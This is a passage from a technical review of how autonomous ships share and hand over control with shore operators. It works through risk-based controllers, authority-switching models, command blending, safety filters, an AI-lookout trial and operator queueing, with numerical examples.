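The ranking favours automation partly because the researchers chose only cases in which a conventional ship ran aground, which leaves out the groundings that crews prevented. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the new failures autonomous ships will have can hardly be identified from the records of conventional ships. The experts also scored autonomous ships at a time when hardly any existed.

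The scoring also has problems. A failure that happens more than once every two hours scores 10 for occurrence, while one that happens once every week to a month scores 5, so the first counts only twice as much despite happening over 84 times as often. Each range runs from the experts' lowest answer to their highest, so consulting more experts can widen it but never narrow it.

The framework is more useful for setting the operational envelope than for switching modes during an encounter. A port authority could use it to decide which modes to allow in a particular channel, one of the uses Fan and colleagues intend. They add that the choice must depend on the connection to the shore, whether a crew can get aboard, and local rules. There is no accepted limit for these scores, so the mode with the lowest risk could still be too dangerous.

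### Supervisory risk control

In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) aim to let a ship assess its own risk during the voyage. They distinguish risk control by a human operator from risk control by the ship's own system, which they call "supervisory risk control", and expect ships to switch between the two depending on the situation and the phase of the voyage.

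Their framework starts with a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which a control action can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to a handover, these might be:

- the action never comes, as when the radar fails and the planner keeps control;
- it comes at the wrong time, as when the planner calls the operator too late to turn;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon, as when the operator gives control back before the traffic has cleared;
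- the action is itself unsafe, as when the planner hands over to an operator who is busy with another ship.

The analyst then looks for the causes of each unsafe action and puts them into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are conditions, such as the state of the radar, and whose arrows show which conditions influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities, which lets a computer update the probabilities across the whole network when new information arrives.

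Suppose the radar is faulty 2 per cent of the time. A self-check raises an alarm in 90 per cent of faulty cases and 5 per cent of healthy ones. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault rises to

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

If a late evasive manoeuvre has a probability of 0.10 with a faulty radar and 0.001 with a healthy one, the network uses the alarm to raise its estimate of the overall probability from about 0.003 to 0.028. This gives the controller a ninefold increase in estimated risk to act on.

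The hazard analysis provides the network's nodes and arrows, but the probabilities must come from another source. According to Utne and colleagues, risk analysts typically build such networks from subjective knowledge.

Thomas Johansen and Ingrid Utne then connected a risk model of this kind to a ship's control system in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022). Their controller chooses which machinery to run, which control mode to use and what speed to aim for, based on both risk and operating costs. In the case study, it selected the best combination along a route as conditions changed. Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), presents the controller as its main result and argues that existing control systems optimise efficiency and cost well but often cannot assess safety.

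Choosing the three settings together makes sense because they affect one another. A second engine makes a loss of power less likely, for instance, which may make a higher speed acceptable near the shore. A simple cost function for such a controller would be

total cost = probability of an accident × loss from the accident + operating cost

Consider a hypothetical ship on a three-hour coastal passage, where a grounding would cost €20 million. One of its control modes is remote control. It has these options:

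| Option | Machinery | Control mode | Speed | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | One engine | Autonomous | 14 knots | €2,000 |
| Backup | Two engines | Autonomous | 14 knots | €2,600 |
| Assisted | Two engines | Remote | 10 knots | €3,900 |

The Bayesian network estimates the probability of grounding for each option in the current weather. The total costs are then:

| Weather | Groundings per 10,000 passages (economy, backup, assisted) | Total cost (economy, backup, assisted) | Choice |
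|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | €2,800, €3,000, €4,100 | Economy |
| Moderate | 2, 1, 0.5 | €6,000, €4,600, €4,900 | Backup |
| Rough | 6, 3, 1.5 | €14,000, €8,600, €6,900 | Assisted |

As the weather gets worse, the controller first starts a second engine and then calls the shore. A fixed wind limit could also trigger the call, but it would not account for the second engine.

If the owner valued a grounding at less than about €8.7 million, the ship would stay under autonomous control even in rough weather. Whoever sets the monetary value of an accident therefore also helps decide whether the ship or the shore operator is in control.

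Treating risk as a constraint avoids some of this. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an autonomous underwater vehicle that follows the underside of sea ice. It also estimates its risk with a Bayesian network, but it maximises the mission's usefulness while keeping the predicted risk below a limit. With a limit of 2 groundings per 10,000 passages, the hypothetical ship would have to call the shore in rough weather, regardless of what a grounding would cost. But in moderate weather it would choose the economy option, which just meets the limit, and would not spend €600 on the second engine to halve the risk. A controller could use both a limit on risk and a price for groundings.

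### Turning a hazard analysis into an optimisation

A hazard analysis can also shape the ship's path directly, without a Bayesian network. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) gives a procedure for converting the written results of an STPA into a cost function for model predictive control. In outline:

1. The analyst picks out the measurable quantities in each safety requirement, such as the distance to shallow water.
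2. Each requirement becomes an inequality, for example that this distance must exceed a minimum.
3. The analyst scores each inequality from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores into a priority number.
4. A cost replaces each inequality. If s is the margin by which the ship meets the requirement, the cost is μe^(−ζs), where μ and ζ are positive constants that are larger for higher priorities.
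5. The analyst adds these costs to those for leaving the planned route, exceeding the intended speed and using power, and adjusts the constants in simulation until the ship behaves as it should.

The researchers applied this to three requirements for avoiding grounding:

| Requirement | Severity × likelihood × detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimum distance from the ground | 9 × 4 × 3 | 108 |
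| Keep an extra safety margin beyond that | 2 × 5 × 3 | 30 |
| Keep the minimum distance, allowing for wind | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 |

The exponential term makes nearby dangers dominate. If μ is 100 and ζ is 0.01 per metre, the penalty is 5 at a margin of 300 metres, 37 at 100 metres, and 100 at zero. At 50 metres inside the minimum distance, it is 165. This penalty is high but finite, so the safety requirement has become an objective that a large enough improvement in other objectives could outweigh.

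A separate limit on total risk guards against this and also divides authority between ship and shore. Operators in the remote operations centre choose between autonomous and remote control and set the limit. The ship then picks its trajectory. If the risk goes above the limit, the ship should take emergency measures or hand control to people. The method assumes that the ship can do so.

The researchers simulated a ship in coastal waters without moving vessels, the COLREGs, waves or currents, so the work covers grounding but not collision. They chose the priority numbers for illustration, and they note that adjusting the constants may weaken the connection between those numbers and the final costs. The final costs might therefore not reflect an analyst's careful ranking of dangers.

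Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, again used the Bayesian network, added an electronic chart, and checked the controller against formal requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. A requirement might be that the ship always stays at least 100 metres from shallow water. A simulated voyage that comes no closer than 130 metres meets this requirement by a margin of 30 metres, while one that comes as close as 80 metres falls short by 20 metres.

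Nobody can simulate every combination of wind, speed and position, so the researchers combined the logic with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate results between the tested conditions and how uncertain each estimate is. A tester can use these estimates to concentrate on conditions where a violation still looks possible. This method covers far more conditions than a few chosen scenarios would, but it checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down, and its results apply to the ship only if the simulator behaves like it.

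Johansen and colleagues also compared the controller with data from a conventional ship on two coastal routes, and found that its speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This is encouraging, since the MASS Code's standard of safety is the conventional ship. But similar behaviour on two ordinary voyages does not rule out differences in the rare conditions that cause accidents.

### When the ship's condition is uncertain

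A controller sometimes cannot tell what condition its own ship is in. A slow turn could come from a current or from a failing rudder. Dhyani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels*, handle this with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The controller holds a probability for each possible condition, called its belief, and updates it after each observation:

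new belief in condition s′ ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

Here T is the probability of moving from condition s to s′ after action a, O is the probability of making observation o in condition s′, and the sum runs over all possible previous conditions s. Dhyani and colleagues use a Bayesian network to update T as risk factors change.

Suppose the controller estimates a 10 per cent chance that the steering is failing. In moderate weather, healthy steering has a 5 per cent chance of starting to fail before the next observation, which raises the estimate to 14.5 per cent. The vessel then turns slowly, which happens 70 per cent of the time when the steering is failing and 10 per cent of the time when it is healthy. This observation raises the estimate to 54 per cent. If harsh weather had made the chance of a new failure 15 per cent, the final estimate would be 68 per cent.

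Suppose too that continuing carries a penalty of 100 if the steering is failing and none otherwise, while stopping carries a penalty of 60 either way. The vessel should continue in moderate weather, where the expected penalty is 54, and stop in harsh weather, where continuing would raise it to 68. A full POMDP also accounts for several future steps, so the best choice may be to make a small test turn first.

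Dhyani and colleagues want the vessel to remain in a minimum-risk condition, which the classification society DNV defines as "a temporary as-safe-as-possible state". This is close to fallback in the MASS Code. Their case study involves an inland vessel in a confined waterway, where stopping is also dangerous because other traffic may have no room to pass. The method advises the vessel's own planning and control system. A designer could add "call the shore operator" as another action, with its own cost and delay.

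### Allowing for an operator who may not intervene

So far, the operator in the calculation takes control whenever that is the best choice, but real operators may be tired, distracted or too trusting. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this in the decision through an override propensity p, the probability that the human takes control when the machine has not requested it.

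Their rules give the human higher authority. The machine can gain control only if both agree. When the machine has control, there are three main possibilities for the next moment:

machine keeps control: V_A

human overrides: p × V_H + (1 − p) × V_A + h

both agree to a handover: V_H + h + a

V_A and V_H are the expected future costs with the machine or the human in control. The takeover cost h covers things like the human's switch of attention, and a is the cost of the machine's request. The method picks the cheapest possibility. An override is worth attempting only if

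V_A − V_H > h / p

Suppose V_A is 100, h is 10 and a is 25:

| Future cost with the operator in control | p | Machine keeps control | Override | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9 | 100 | 92 | 115 | Override |
| 80 | 0.4 | 100 | 102 | 115 | Machine keeps control |
| 50 | 0.9 | 100 | 65 | 85 | Override |
| 50 | 0.4 | 100 | 90 | 85 | Agreed handover |

The ship can rely on an attentive operator to overrule it when necessary, but if the operator is inattentive, it has to request help when the danger is serious and otherwise continues alone. The second row is troubling because the method leaves the machine in charge even though the operator would do better. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers use alerts and workload management to influence p, which would often be better than accepting a low value.

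The published switching conditions for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs can be computed in advance, but they don't always select the option with the lowest cost. If p is 0.5, h is 10, a is 2 and the operator's advantage is 8, they select an agreed handover, although its cost is 4 higher than that of leaving the machine in control. A designer would do better to compare the three costs directly.

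Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on controlling the altitude of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. Switching control between the human and the machine gave a lower penalty than leaving either in control throughout. This is a weak test because the method can also leave one of them in control throughout, so it should never do worse in its own model. A quadrotor also responds to commands far faster than a ship, and altitude control involves no other traffic.

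They leave matching p to real operators for future work, but propose estimating it from observed interventions. On a ship this could be misleading, because an operator who rarely intervenes may be inattentive, or may be watching closely and finding nothing wrong. To tell which is true, a remote operations centre would need cases in which the planner had clearly made a mistake.

### Probabilities nobody can check

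The hypothetical ship called the shore in rough weather because remote control was assumed to reduce groundings from 3 to 1.5 per 10,000 passages. If remote control reduced them only to 2.5, it would cost €8,900 in total and the ship should keep control. No expert can reliably distinguish a rate of 1.5 from one of 2.5, and a company would need tens of thousands of similar passages to measure the difference.

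A designer can at least check how much this uncertainty matters. In the example, remote control is the better choice as long as its figure stays below 2.35. If the experts' estimates range from 0.5 to 2, the decision holds for all of them. If they range from 1 to 5, the controller's supposed optimum is a guess, and a fixed rule that people can understand might be just as good.

### Switching back and forth

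A single threshold can also cause repeated handovers. Suppose the risk index over six updates is 0.14, 0.16, 0.14, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.09. If the ship hands control to the shore above 0.15 and takes it back below 0.15, control passes between them four times. Each handover interrupts someone and creates a moment when the operator's understanding of who has control may not match the planner's recorded state.

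The usual remedy is to set two thresholds. If the ship hands control to the shore when the value rises above 0.15 but takes it back only when the value falls below 0.10, the same sequence causes two handovers. A minimum period in each mode works similarly, but it needs an exception for emergencies.

Banik and Hovakimyan's takeover costs produce such a gap automatically. With the numbers above and p at 0.9, the operator should take control once their advantage exceeds about 11 and give it back only if the machine's advantage exceeds 35, the sum of the two takeover costs. Between those thresholds, whoever has control keeps it. Zhang and Furusho describe the ship's level as constantly unstable but include no margin around the fifth level, so control could pass ashore repeatedly if a target kept disappearing behind waves.

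A wide gap between the two thresholds keeps the operator occupied with the ship after the danger has mostly passed. If a centre has few operators, the lower threshold may affect its capacity more than the upper one.

### A handover that comes too late

In *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (2022), a case study of autonomous ferries, the safe transition from autonomous to manual mode in critical situations largely characterises the new risks. A handover can be the right decision in every respect except timing. It is worth attempting only if

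time until collision > time to take over + time to manoeuvre

Two ships 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes. If the autonomous ship needs 5 minutes to turn clear, 7 minutes remain for the handover. The alarm and the link take half a minute, and the operator needs 3 minutes to understand the traffic and decide. The handover therefore takes 3.5 minutes and succeeds, but if the operator first has to spend 4 minutes making another ship safe, it takes 7.5 minutes and fails.

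The average handover time hides this problem. If the operator is free 80 per cent of the time, the average handover takes 4.3 minutes, well within the limit, yet one in five comes too late. A switching rule should therefore use a longer takeover time, such as one that 99 per cent of handovers stay within. Simulator experiments could provide this figure. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), for instance, used simulated interventions to study five influences on remote supervision, including the operator's skillset.

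Optimising the switch doesn't solve the timing problem by itself. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, a successful takeover takes effect at the next time step, and the takeover cost represents the burden of switching but doesn't delay it. A ship's designer would have to add a transition period during which the planner keeps steering. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, the ship enters fail-to-safe if the operator doesn't respond. That manoeuvre also takes time, so the planner has to start it while there is still room, rather than wait for the operator's time to run out.

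In the example with the busy operator, the planner should immediately start its own evasive turn and notify the shore. The operator can still overrule the planner, but the ship's safety no longer depends on a quick answer.

### Operator time in the search itself

Each of these methods produces a single decision. Banik and Hovakimyan include the takeover cost in one total, and Johansen and Utne's controller weighs risk against operating cost. None of them searches for a Pareto set with the operator's involvement as a separate objective, as was done for the routes past the fishing boats. Fan and colleagues suggest that choosing a mode may be a problem with several attributes, but they leave the question open.

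A single total can hide a practical obstacle. In rough weather, the hypothetical ship chose remote control at an operating cost of €3,900, which includes three hours of an operator's pay. If every operator is busy, that option does not exist at any price. A Pareto search would list operator time separately:

| Option | Groundings per 10,000 passages | Operating cost | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
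| Economy | 6 | €2,000 | None |
| Backup | 3 | €2,600 | None |
| Assisted for the whole passage | 1.5 | €3,900 | 180 minutes |
| Assisted in the narrow part only | 2 | €3,000 | 40 minutes |

The last option is new, and appears only if the search can change the control mode along the path, giving each leg its own mode as well as its own course and speed. It frees the operator for 140 minutes but adds half a grounding per 10,000 passages. A centre with an operator available for 40 minutes could choose it. A centre with nobody available would know before departure that it should either delay the ship until the weather improves or accept twice the risk of full assistance.

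Choosing among these options would itself take up an operator's time, so the choice belongs in the planning before the passage, when the centre can still reserve someone for the narrow part.

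## Combining the operator's commands with the planner's

A handover gives control to one party at a time, but other designs let the operator and the planner act on the same manoeuvre. Some let the operator correct the planner's choice of course, while others merge the two parties' steering commands into one. One risk of merging is that the ship may receive a command that neither party gave.

### A map of safe courses and speeds

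Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, describe a system from Delft and Wuhan that shows the operator a map of possible manoeuvres, with change of course on one axis and change of speed on the other. A red area covers the combinations that would lead to a collision, the blank area is safe, and an asterisk marks the system's choice. If the operator does nothing, the system carries out that choice. The operator can replace it by selecting another point, and an alarm sounds if that point lies in the red area.

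The software finds the red area with a method called the velocity obstacle. It predicts where the other ship will be at a given moment and draws a safety circle around that position. It then works out which changes of course and speed would put its own ship inside the circle at that moment, allowing for how the ship responds to commands. It repeats this for other moments and merges the results to get the whole area.

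In the earlier crossing example, a northbound ship meets a westbound one on its starboard side, both at 12 knots. If they must pass at least 1 nautical mile apart and turns take no time, the northbound ship's unsafe courses run from about 39 degrees to port to 7 degrees to starboard. Turning 10 degrees to starboard or slowing to 10 knots would keep the ships far enough apart. The map shows both options.

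In automatic mode, the Delft system returns to the planned course and speed if they are safe. If not, it keeps its latest setting, and if that is unsafe too, it looks for the smallest safe change. It penalises changes of speed heavily, so it usually changes course instead. This mode does not take the COLREGs into account. Huang and colleagues leave compliance to the operator because interpreting the rules depends on experience.

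The researchers tested the system in simulations of an 88-metre ship heading north at 10 knots, with another ship crossing from starboard. The system turned to port, which avoided a collision but broke the COLREGs as they read them. When they entered a starboard turn, as an operator would, the ship kept to it and did not swing back to port. In another simulation, several ships using the system headed for the same point, and all stayed at least 0.2 nautical miles apart. These ships took turns choosing manoeuvres and shared their predicted tracks, which made avoiding collisions much easier than it would be in real traffic.

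The simulated ship sometimes turned back and forth. The software approximates the ship's motion, so the edge of the red area shifts slightly as the ship manoeuvres. The ship would return to its planned course as soon as that appeared safe, then turn away again when it no longer did. Controlling the ship's actual direction of travel instead of its heading reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An operator who picks a point just outside the red area could have the same trouble, so the display needs a margin around that area.

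The operator can also help when the automatic mode finds no answer. That mode simplifies the safe area to make the calculation easier, which may discard safe manoeuvres that the operator can still see on the map. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to monitor the system constantly. If the operator is busy with another ship, the unlawful port turn goes ahead. It would be safer to put the clear rules into the planner and leave only the exceptions to the operator. Huang and colleagues also did not study how people use the system, leaving that for later work.

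### Sharing a command

Blending combines the two commands directly. In its usual form,

command = α × operator's command + (1 − α) × planner's command

where α is the operator's share, between 0 and 1. If the operator asks for 20 degrees of starboard rudder, the planner asks for 10, and α is 0.7, the ship gets 17. As *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, switching control is a special case in which one party has the whole share.

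The two shares add up to one so that the blended command doesn't exceed the commands that went into it, as Trautman (2015) explains in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. He also notes that much of the research on shared control consists of inventing rules for setting the shares.

The simplest rule gives each command a constant weight. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb. *SAPS* (2026), a study of robots that people steer remotely, compares an even blend with a complete takeover and with a share that depends on how well the two commands agree. It measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.98 for courses 10 degrees apart and 0 for courses at right angles. The cosine doesn't show which command is right, so a designer still has to decide whose share should grow when the two differ.

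The division of control can also depend on risk and human ability. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Allocating control authority based on driving risk and driver's ability*, estimated risk from measures such as the time to collision, and used acceleration and steering to predict when a driver's ability was declining. Under their model, the car would have intervened 0.62 seconds before the driver braked in simulated collisions and 1.03 seconds before in near-collisions. This method is harder to apply to a shore operator, who may not touch the controls for hours, leaving the software little evidence for judging their ability.

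An operator's heavy workload is a poor reason for a remote operations centre to reduce α when the operator gives a deliberate command. A distracted operator's commands are more likely to be late or clumsy, but one who interrupts other work to steer a ship has probably seen something serious. Workload is a good reason to let the planner act when the operator gives no command.

Lü, Jiang and Wang (2026) review the field in *Advance in human-machine shared navigation control system of maritime autonomous surface ships*, from modelling operators' behaviour to handling faults. They treat dynamic allocation of authority as a defining feature of shared control. The directions they list for future research include conversing with the ship through large language models and allocating authority by game theory. A game-theoretic method models the operator and the planner as two players with their own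 aims, each steering in anticipation of the other. Engineers have already proposed such methods for cars.

### An AI lookout and its override

One blending rule has run on a real vessel. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested a fallback system on the *milliAmpere1*, a 5-metre electric research boat in Norway. The system acts after an alarm until the operator takes over. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and responds in text, because an ordinary planner can locate a buoy but can't interpret the flag on it as a warning of divers below.

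The system works as follows:

1. A monitor compares the camera image with a store of normal scenes and raises an alarm if the image is too unusual.
2. Software identifies the water in the image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths across it.
3. The vision-language model selects a path or tells the boat to hold position, and gives a brief reason.
4. The boat follows the path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

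If the model fails to answer properly, the boat holds position. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time, and the following formula combines the two commands:

command = (1 − α) × machine + (0.5 + 0.5α) × human

Here α measures progress towards full manual control. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set transition time while the operator pushes the joystick past a threshold.

| α | Machine's factor | Human's factor | Sum |
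|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The factors add up to 1.5 − 0.5α, which is more than one until the takeover is complete. If the machine and the operator each command 100 newtons of forward thrust, the formula initially gives 150. Christensen and colleagues apply the formula before the software divides the force among the boat's four thrusters, so the usual thruster limits still apply to the result. These limits prevent an impossible command but do not correct the sum, so if the thrusters can deliver 150 newtons, the boat gets 50% more thrust than either the machine or the operator commanded.

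The formula does have practical advantages. When the joystick is at rest, the machine's command applies in full, and the boat responds as soon as the operator touches the joystick. Scaling the factors to add up to one would reduce the machine's command to two-thirds even when the operator isn't steering.

Christensen and colleagues write that the rule guarantees at least 50 per cent human authority. This is true in the sense that at least half of the operator's command always gets through, but at the start the operator's factor is only a third of the total. If the machine pushes to port and the operator pushes equally hard to starboard, the boat at first continues to port. The two commands cancel out when α reaches one-third, and the operator prevails after that. With a transition time of 3 seconds, this takes 1 second, which is probably acceptable for a slow boat. A longer transition would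 be harder to reconcile with the MASS Code's requirement for an immediate override.

When the operator releases the joystick, α falls back to 0 after a delay and the machine regains control, which is useful if the link fails. But an operator may also centre the joystick to let the boat drift, and the formula cannot distinguish this from an operator who has gone. A separate button for returning control would distinguish the two cases.

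### What the lookout recognised

The researchers tested the vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards. They used an image-editing model to add the fires and signs to photographs. Another AI model compared each answer with a description written by people and scored it from 0 to 1. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, and the rest was for explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible action. Two of OpenAI's models scored as follows:

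| Scene | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Warning sign | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Person overboard | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Diver flag | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All scenes | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Average response time | 5.7 s | 59.2 s |

The slower model was only slightly better, so the faster one looks more useful for a moving vessel. Both often misread the diver flag, a small marker with a specific meaning at sea. Newer models would probably do better.

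The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60 per cent of them agreed. The best model, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, chose an acceptable option in 27 of the 40 scenes, taking the majority of three answers. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. GPT-4.1 described scenes well but chose an acceptable option in only 18, the same as always holding position. An operator therefore can't assume that a convincing explanation on the screen comes with an equally good path.

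In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the choices GPT-5 made at low effort. After a minute, the boat was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, whereas keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. More than half of the average gain comes from a single scene, in which the boat gained 19.5 metres.

In a separate test, the alarm caught all ten artificial anomalies and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of 100 normal images. The monitor checks up to one image per second. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 25 seconds, which would matter a great deal if every alarm called an operator. Errors in successive images are probably related, so measuring the true rate would require a test on continuous video.

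Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on the water with a diver flag, raising the alarm by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, during which the boat would cover about 31 metres at its normal 2 knots. Each run had a different shore operator. Three had no boating experience, and none of the five had driven a boat remotely. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, although only one boat was running. All five recognised the anomaly to some extent, took control and brought the boat safely to the dock.

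Several participants were unsure whether the automation was steering or only making suggestions. They also found the AI's text too long to read while acting, and missed details on the map when they were watching the camera. The five runs show that the whole sequence can work on a real boat. However, confusion about who is steering is a particular problem for blended control, because the operator and the automation may both be steering at the same time.

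### When the average is worse than either command

If the operator and the planner want to pass an obstacle on opposite sides, blending their commands equally sends the ship straight at it. Trautman's (2016) central objection to blending, in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, is that two safe commands can produce a collision.

For the crossing ships, a 60-degree turn to port would leave 1.9 nautical miles between them, and a 30-degree turn to starboard would leave 2.0. An even blend of the two is a 15-degree turn to port, which would leave only about 100 metres. Holding course would leave 0.7 nautical miles, so the blended turn is far more dangerous than not turning.

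Blending the operator's command with the planner's works when every command between them is safe. For example, the operator might command a turn of 20 degrees to starboard and the planner 30 degrees, with every turn in that range clearing the other ship. If there are unsafe commands between the two, a blend could be one of them. A planner could check the whole range, blend only if all of it is safe, and otherwise use either the operator's command or its own.

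Some commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* gives the example of "up" and "right" on a grid, and instead blends the probabilities of the two moves and then picks one at random. This makes the blend well defined, but an operator who has asked to pass north of an anchorage would hardly accept a random choice between north and south.

### Choosing between whole plans

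Trautman's alternative is to choose a complete plan that suits both parties. The planner keeps several possible paths instead of only its favourite, and gives each a probability that reflects how safe and efficient it is. The software also estimates what the operator intends and how well each path agrees with it. In simplified form,

score = probability of the path × agreement with the operator

agreement = e^(−d² / 2γ)

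where d is the gap between the path and the operator's command, and γ sets how much disagreement the method tolerates. Suppose the planner gives a 60-degree port turn a probability of 0.6 and a 20-degree starboard turn 0.4, and the operator steers 30 degrees to starboard. With γ at 900, the port turn scores 0.007 and the starboard turn 0.38. The ship turns 20 degrees to starboard, which is safe and close to what the operator wanted.

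Trautman proved that ordinary blending is a special case of this method, in which each party has only one plan, and that the method is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement between the parties. Both proofs assume that the probability model is correct, so they don't apply to a ship whose model is wrong. The 2016 paper illustrates the method with thought experiments. To use the method on a ship, someone would have to find out how well a few joystick movements reveal what a shore operator intends.

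The approach suits multi-objective planning because a Pareto search already produces several complete paths. The planner could infer from the operator's first joystick movement which of these the operator wants, and the screen could show that path. If it is wrong, the operator can correct it before the ship has turned far.

### Limiting commands to a safe set

Another way to avoid a dangerous blend is to let the operator steer and change only unsafe commands. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such a safety filter as changing the proposed command as little as necessary:

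minimise |command − operator's command|², subject to the command being safe

A common way to define "safe" is a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. For example, let h be the distance to a shoal minus 100 metres, and let κ be 0.02 per second. At 300 metres from the shoal, the boat may approach it at up to 4 metres per second. At 150 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 100 metres it is zero. The operator hardly notices the filter in open water and meets more resistance nearer the danger.

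*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) applies this to uncrewed boats, replacing an unsafe combination of rudder and thrust with the closest safe one. The original command comes from a controller, not a person. In *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (2021), He, Ghasemi and colleagues deal with unpredictable human input. Their software infers what the person wants, sets the safety limits accordingly, and keeps the robot within them. They demonstrated it on a simulated two-jointed arm.

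The closest safe command may still surprise the operator. In the crossing example, if the operator steers 15 degrees to port, the closest safe command is 7 degrees to starboard, so the filter turns the ship to starboard. If the operator steers 18 degrees to port, the closest safe command is 39 degrees to port, so a small movement of the joystick reverses the turn. The filter also depends on the accuracy of its vessel model, which did not include the current in the river trials by Gonzalez and colleagues.

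A more basic difficulty is that the operator may be right to give a command that a safeguard overrides. Trautman describes a robot in a crowded hallway whose operator hears that a lift is coming and so knows the crowd is about to clear. A safeguard that ignores commands it classes as unsafe would reject the operator's direct route and steer the robot to the side. At sea, an operator might have agreed by radio that the other ship will turn, while the safeguard still assumes that ship will hold its course.

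A filter that the operator cannot switch off would also conflict with the MASS Code's provision for an independent override. The Delft system's alarm is a better model because it warns the operator about an unsafe choice. A designer could require a second, deliberate action to confirm such a command. This would stop most accidental joystick commands and still let the operator act on information the planner lacks.

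## How many ships an operator can supervise

A safeguard that requires the operator to confirm a dangerous command works only if the operator is attending to that ship. An onboard planner takes up the operator's attention when it requests help from shore, so finding an acceptable path without help leaves the operator freer to attend to other ships. The number of ships one person can supervise therefore depends partly on how often the planners need help.

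### A queue for one operator

In an invented and simplified example, one operator supervises six ships. Each ship calls at random, on average once every three hours. Calls take 12 minutes on average, though most are shorter and a few are much longer. The operator handles one call at a time, in order of arrival. Queueing theory then gives

busy share ρ = number of ships × calls per ship per hour × hours per call

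average wait = average call length × ρ / (1 − ρ)

For six ships, ρ is 6 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the average wait is 12 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 8 minutes.

| Ships | Operator busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 3 minutes | 16% |
| 6 | 40% | 8 minutes | 34% |
| 10 | 67% | 24 minutes | 60% |
| 12 | 80% | 48 minutes | 75% |

The last column uses the earlier head-on encounter. Of the 12 minutes before collision, the turn takes 5 and the handover 3.5, which leaves 3.5 for waiting. Twelve minutes is a realistic warning time. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes a Japanese simulator study in which the navigation system gives up full autonomy if another ship will pass too close within 12 minutes. An 8-minute wait uses two-thirds of the 12 minutes, and a 24-minute wait ends 12 minutes after the closest approach.

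A call's average wait triples when the number of ships rises from six to ten, although the operator still seems to have a third of the shift free. At fifteen ships, calls arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

These figures are rough. In the formula, a ship can call again while it is still waiting. If ships can't do that, the average wait falls to about 5 minutes for six ships and about 12 minutes for ten. But real calls are not independent. Fog can make four ships in the same strait call almost at once, and waits then become much longer than the formula predicts.

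Taking urgent calls first greatly shortens their wait. Suppose a quarter of the calls are urgent and the operator interrupts any other work to answer them. With ten ships, urgent calls then wait 2.4 minutes on average, but 13 per cent of them still wait more than 3.5 minutes. The operator also has to leave another ship halfway through a problem, which is acceptable only if that ship can operate safely without help for a while.

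The planners can also shorten the queue by calling the operator less often. If they avoid a quarter of all calls, the average wait falls from 8 minutes to 5 with six ships, and from 24 to 12 with ten. A minute of operator time is therefore worth more when the operator is busy, and an optimiser that gives operator time a fixed weight will call too often at busy times. Path C, which passed the fishing boats and needed 15 minutes of an operator's attention, might be a sensible choice for a centre with three ships but a poor one with ten.

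### Experiments with several ships

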